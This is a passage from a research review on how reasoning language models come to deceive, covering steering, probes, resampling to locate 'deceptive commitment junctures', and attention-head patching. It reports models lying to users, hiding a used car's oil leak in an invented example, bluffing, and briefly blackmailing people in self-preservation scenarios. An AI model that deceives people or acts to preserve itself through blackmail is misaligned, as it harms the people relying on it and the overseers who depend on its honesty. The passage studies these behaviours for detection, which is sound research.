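Their steering experiment is more informative. It shows that what a model writes in its reasoning doesn't always determine its answer. Under the prompt that allowed lying, adding a direction to layers 39–55 raised the share of lies from 0% to 40%. In one case, the model's reasoning about whether a bat is a mammal ended with "So I'll say Yes", but it answered "No". The researchers were still adding the direction while the model answered, so the steered model could depart from its conclusion at that point.

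### When an answer becomes readable

Other studies support the idea that a reasoning model may not have an answer ready when the prompt ends. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers. A probe on the prompt identified the final answer 17.8% of the time, no better than guessing. Accuracy was still 18.2% sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, then rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before.

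A probe on the token just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, but it identified the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to guessing. Looking for lies in the middle of a reasoning text can therefore mislead. If a model considers telling the user that Australia's capital is Sydney and then decides against it, a probe could read "Sydney" just before the model mentions it, even though the model never decided to lie.

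*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a similarly late change in a model's choice of action. Probes had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68 for the first three-quarters of the reasoning, hardly better than a baseline that used only the text, then jumped to 0.976 at the end. By then the model has written its explanation, so the probes may only be detecting a decision already stated in the text.

Some decisions come early. Han and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, on exam questions, the final answer was easier to read than the next mention, although they used a different kind of probe there. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call an external tool. Steering along the direction that predicted the choice changed it in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test, and the reasoning often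 contained excuses for the new choice.

Nobody seems to have established which pattern QwQ follows when it lies. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a suitable method, which finds the direction from "no" runs to "yes" runs at the last token before the reasoning and tests whether it predicts the answer on new questions. For QwQ, the runs would have to come only from threatening prompts and be labelled by their eventual answers, so that the presence of a threat couldn't predict which answers were lies.

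### Finding the sentence by resampling

*The Point of No Return* looks for the sentence where a run turns towards deception, using only the model's own text. Merrill and Srivastava take a piece of reasoning that ended in deception, keep everything up to a given sentence, and let the model finish it 50 times. The share of deceptive endings estimates the chance of deception at that point:

p(k) = deceptive endings after sentence k / continuations sampled

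They call the boundary a deceptive commitment juncture if p(k) is more than 0.3 above p(k − 1), and an honest one if it is more than 0.3 below.

Suppose a model is selling a used car with an oil leak, and the buyer asks about the engine. The results might look like this invented example:

| Reasoning so far ends with | Endings that hide the leak | p | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "The buyer wants to know about leaks." | 20 of 50 | 0.40 | |
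| 2. "Mentioning it would lower the price." | 22 of 50 | 0.44 | +0.04 |
| 3. "I'll say the engine has been reliable." | 46 of 50 | 0.92 | +0.48 |
| 4. "That should reassure him." | 47 of 50 | 0.94 | +0.02 |

Sentence 3 is the juncture. Sentence 2 sounds more self-interested than sentence 1, but it barely changes the outcome.

The jump also has to be offset by lower chances of deception after other sentences the model could have written. Suppose that after sentence 2 it writes something like sentence 3 on 40% of runs, and on the other 60% writes sentences that lead to deception only 12% of the time. The average is 0.4 × 0.92 + 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.44, the same as the chance after sentence 2. The activity at sentence 2 had not determined that this run would lie. That depended largely on the random draw of the next few words, so no map of layers at an earlier token could have shown the result.

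Merrill and Srivastava ran this on four reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The model played a card game that allows bluffing, guided someone through a maze, gave investment advice on commission, sold a used car, or negotiated a job offer. The rules of each simulation determine what counts as deceptive, such as claiming a better job offer that doesn't exist. They collected 100,000 reasoning texts, half honest and half deceptive. Testing every sentence would have taken too much compute, so they first searched for the point where deception became more likely than not, then repeatedly halved the stretch where its probability rose most. They estimated this probability for about 1.46 million sentences, using 94 million continuations.

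The threshold of 0.3 is about three standard errors of the difference between two estimates. With 14 or 15 sentences tested per text, noise alone should produce a false juncture in at most about 2% of texts. The researchers found deceptive junctures in far more of them:

| Model | Deceptive texts with a juncture | Average position in the text |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% |
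| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% |

When the chance of deception jumps, it tends to do so a little after the middle of the text. But in three of the four models, most deceptive texts have no jump. In those texts, the chance may have risen in small steps or been high from the start. Estimating it from the prompt alone, before the first sentence, would show which. If it was already high, the prompt had made the lie likely, and it would be worth mapping the layers at the prompt's last token.

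A model's likelihood of lying could plausibly rise gradually as it reasons. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model exam questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint, pasted increasingly long portions of that reasoning after the question, and let the model continue. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually with the length of the portion, and no single sentence was responsible. The same method would be useful for studying lies. If reasoning written under a threat still led to a lie after the threat was removed, the text itself would be causing the lie.

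Macar and colleagues also give a reason to doubt a model's stated motives. In scenarios where models blackmailed someone, removing sentences about self-preservation and preventing them from coming back had almost no effect on the outcome, while doing the same to sentences that made a plan had more. A remark about deletion in QwQ's reasoning might have just as little effect.

People can see a difference at the junctures. When workers read a snippet that stopped just before the juncture, a majority predicted deception for 26.1% of examples. Including the juncture sentence raised that to 78.7%. These sentences often announce a plan, so a juncture may be where the model writes down its decision. This result doesn't show whether the model's internal activity already leaned toward deception a few tokens earlier.

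The labels are less reliable in some settings. In the maze, any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even a careless one. The maze prompt also gives the guide the goal of keeping the explorer in the maze longer, which is close to an instruction to give bad directions.

### What predicts a jump, and which heads support it

Merrill and Srivastava next tried to predict junctures in one setting with a classifier trained on the other four. Classifiers based on word counts performed at about chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.54, because a model that commits to deception talks about commissions in one setting and cards in another.

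Attention features transferred better, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.73. They measure how much attention the last token of each sentence gives to the current sentence rather than earlier ones, how concentrated that attention is, and how sharply it has changed since previous sentences. Activations from the final layer scored 0.65 to 0.71. The comparison slightly disadvantages activations, because the final layer is the most geared to predicting the next token, and a middle layer might have done better.

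The attention signal may have nothing to do with deception. Similar features predicted honest junctures about as well, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.71. Attention may shift this way whenever a model stops weighing options and picks one. A good control would be junctures in a choice that doesn't involve honesty, such as which of two routes is shorter.

To look for a cause, the researchers took each deceptive juncture sentence and an honest sentence that the model had written after the same text. They estimated what would happen if each attention head's activity came from the honest sentence instead, by multiplying the difference in activity by the slope of the deceptive sentence's probability. This avoids a separate run for every head. They then chose the smallest set of top-ranked heads that, when actually patched, halved the sentence's average probability per token in the card game, and tested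 the set elsewhere. The table shows how far that probability fell:

| Model | Heads chosen | Card game | New settings | Random heads, new settings | Unrelated deceptive donors, new settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 (4.1%) | 57.6% | 52.8% | 12.6% | 18.7% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 (3.3%) | 53.2% | 48.2% | 11.4% | 20.6% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 (0.8%) | 45.5% | 30.7% | 3.1% | 21.0% |
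| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 (8.3%) | 75.4% | 77.3% | 28.8% | 69.1% |

The heads clearly matter more than random ones, and they also matter in settings that were not used to choose them. In GPT-OSS, though, activity from unrelated deceptive sentences worked nearly as well as honest activity, so most of the effect there could be disruption. The honest activity also had an advantage in every model because it came from continuations of the same text. Using activity from honest sentences in unrelated texts would show whether the heads carry honesty in general or only the plan in that sentence.

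Making a sentence less probable doesn't necessarily reduce deception either, since the model could deceive in other words. The researchers checked this in Qwen-7B by steering the chosen heads for the first 50 tokens after texts that were likely to end in deception. The rate of deception fell in all five settings, from 63.0% to 51.9% on average. This effect is much smaller than the patching figures suggest, although the model could return to deception once the steering stopped.

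### Are honest answers more stable?

If lies depend partly on chance, small disturbances might undo them more easily than honest answers. *Think Before You Lie* reports this pattern in several models that had to choose between an honest and a deceptive action. In one dilemma, a manager praises someone for a colleague's analysis, and that person will lose a raise if they correct the mistake. The study measures what the model recommends, not whether the model itself lies.

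The models chose honesty about 80% of the time when they had to answer at once, and more often after reasoning. Deceptive recommendations were much more likely than honest ones to change when the researchers reworded the dilemma, sampled new reasoning, or added noise to a middle layer as the model wrote. The researchers conclude that deception occupies smaller, less stable regions of the model's activity.

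For new samples, however, the result follows from honesty being more common, and no special geometry is needed to explain it. Suppose a model answers 100 dilemmas twice, with 80 honest answers each time. The number of answers that change from honest to deceptive must equal the number that change from deceptive to honest. If 14 change in each direction, that is 17.5% of the 80 honest answers and 70% of the 20 deceptive ones.

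Adding noise is a better test, but it also changes the words of the reasoning, so it may partly have the same effect as resampling the reasoning. When the researchers added noise once, just before an immediate answer, honest and deceptive choices were about equally stable in nearly every model.

Their most direct test of the geometry uses the last layer. They took two pieces of reasoning that ended in the same kind of recommendation and the same option letter, and recorded the vector just before the letter. They then moved in small steps along a curved path from one vector to the other, checking whether the letter's probability stayed above 0.5 all the way. The table shows how often it did:

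| Model | Added noise | Honest pairs | Deceptive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | none | 100% | 49.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 1.0 | 87.4% | 38.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | none | 100% | 83.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 99.5% | 83.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | none | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.0 | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.0 | 82.2% | 72.7% |

The difference is large in Olmo, moderate in the bigger Gemma, and almost absent in the smaller Gemma until the noise is strong. The researchers suggest that the deceptive regions have holes or consist of separate pieces.

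The mathematics of the last layer makes that unlikely. After it, the model only rescales the vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, so the gap between the scores of "A" and any other token is a weighted sum of the vector's entries. If the gap is 4 at one end of a straight path and 2 at the other, it is 3 halfway along. The probability of "A" is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gap)), summed over all other tokens

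which is above 0.5 when the sum is below 1. Because the sum is a convex function of the vector, it can't rise above 1 between two points where it is below 1. The curved path only makes the gaps larger. The vectors that give "A" a probability above 0.5 therefore form a single region without holes, whether the recommendation is honest or deceptive.

Without noise, a drop below 0.5 has two possible causes. The probability may already have been below 0.5 at one end of the interpolation, which would mean Olmo assigned lower probabilities to its deceptive recommendations. Or the altered vector may have passed through more of the network before the scoring step. The probabilities at the two ends would show which. To look for islands of deception, an experimenter would have to interpolate in an earlier layer, where the rest of the network can bend the path, and compare honest and deceptive pairs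 with equal starting probabilities.
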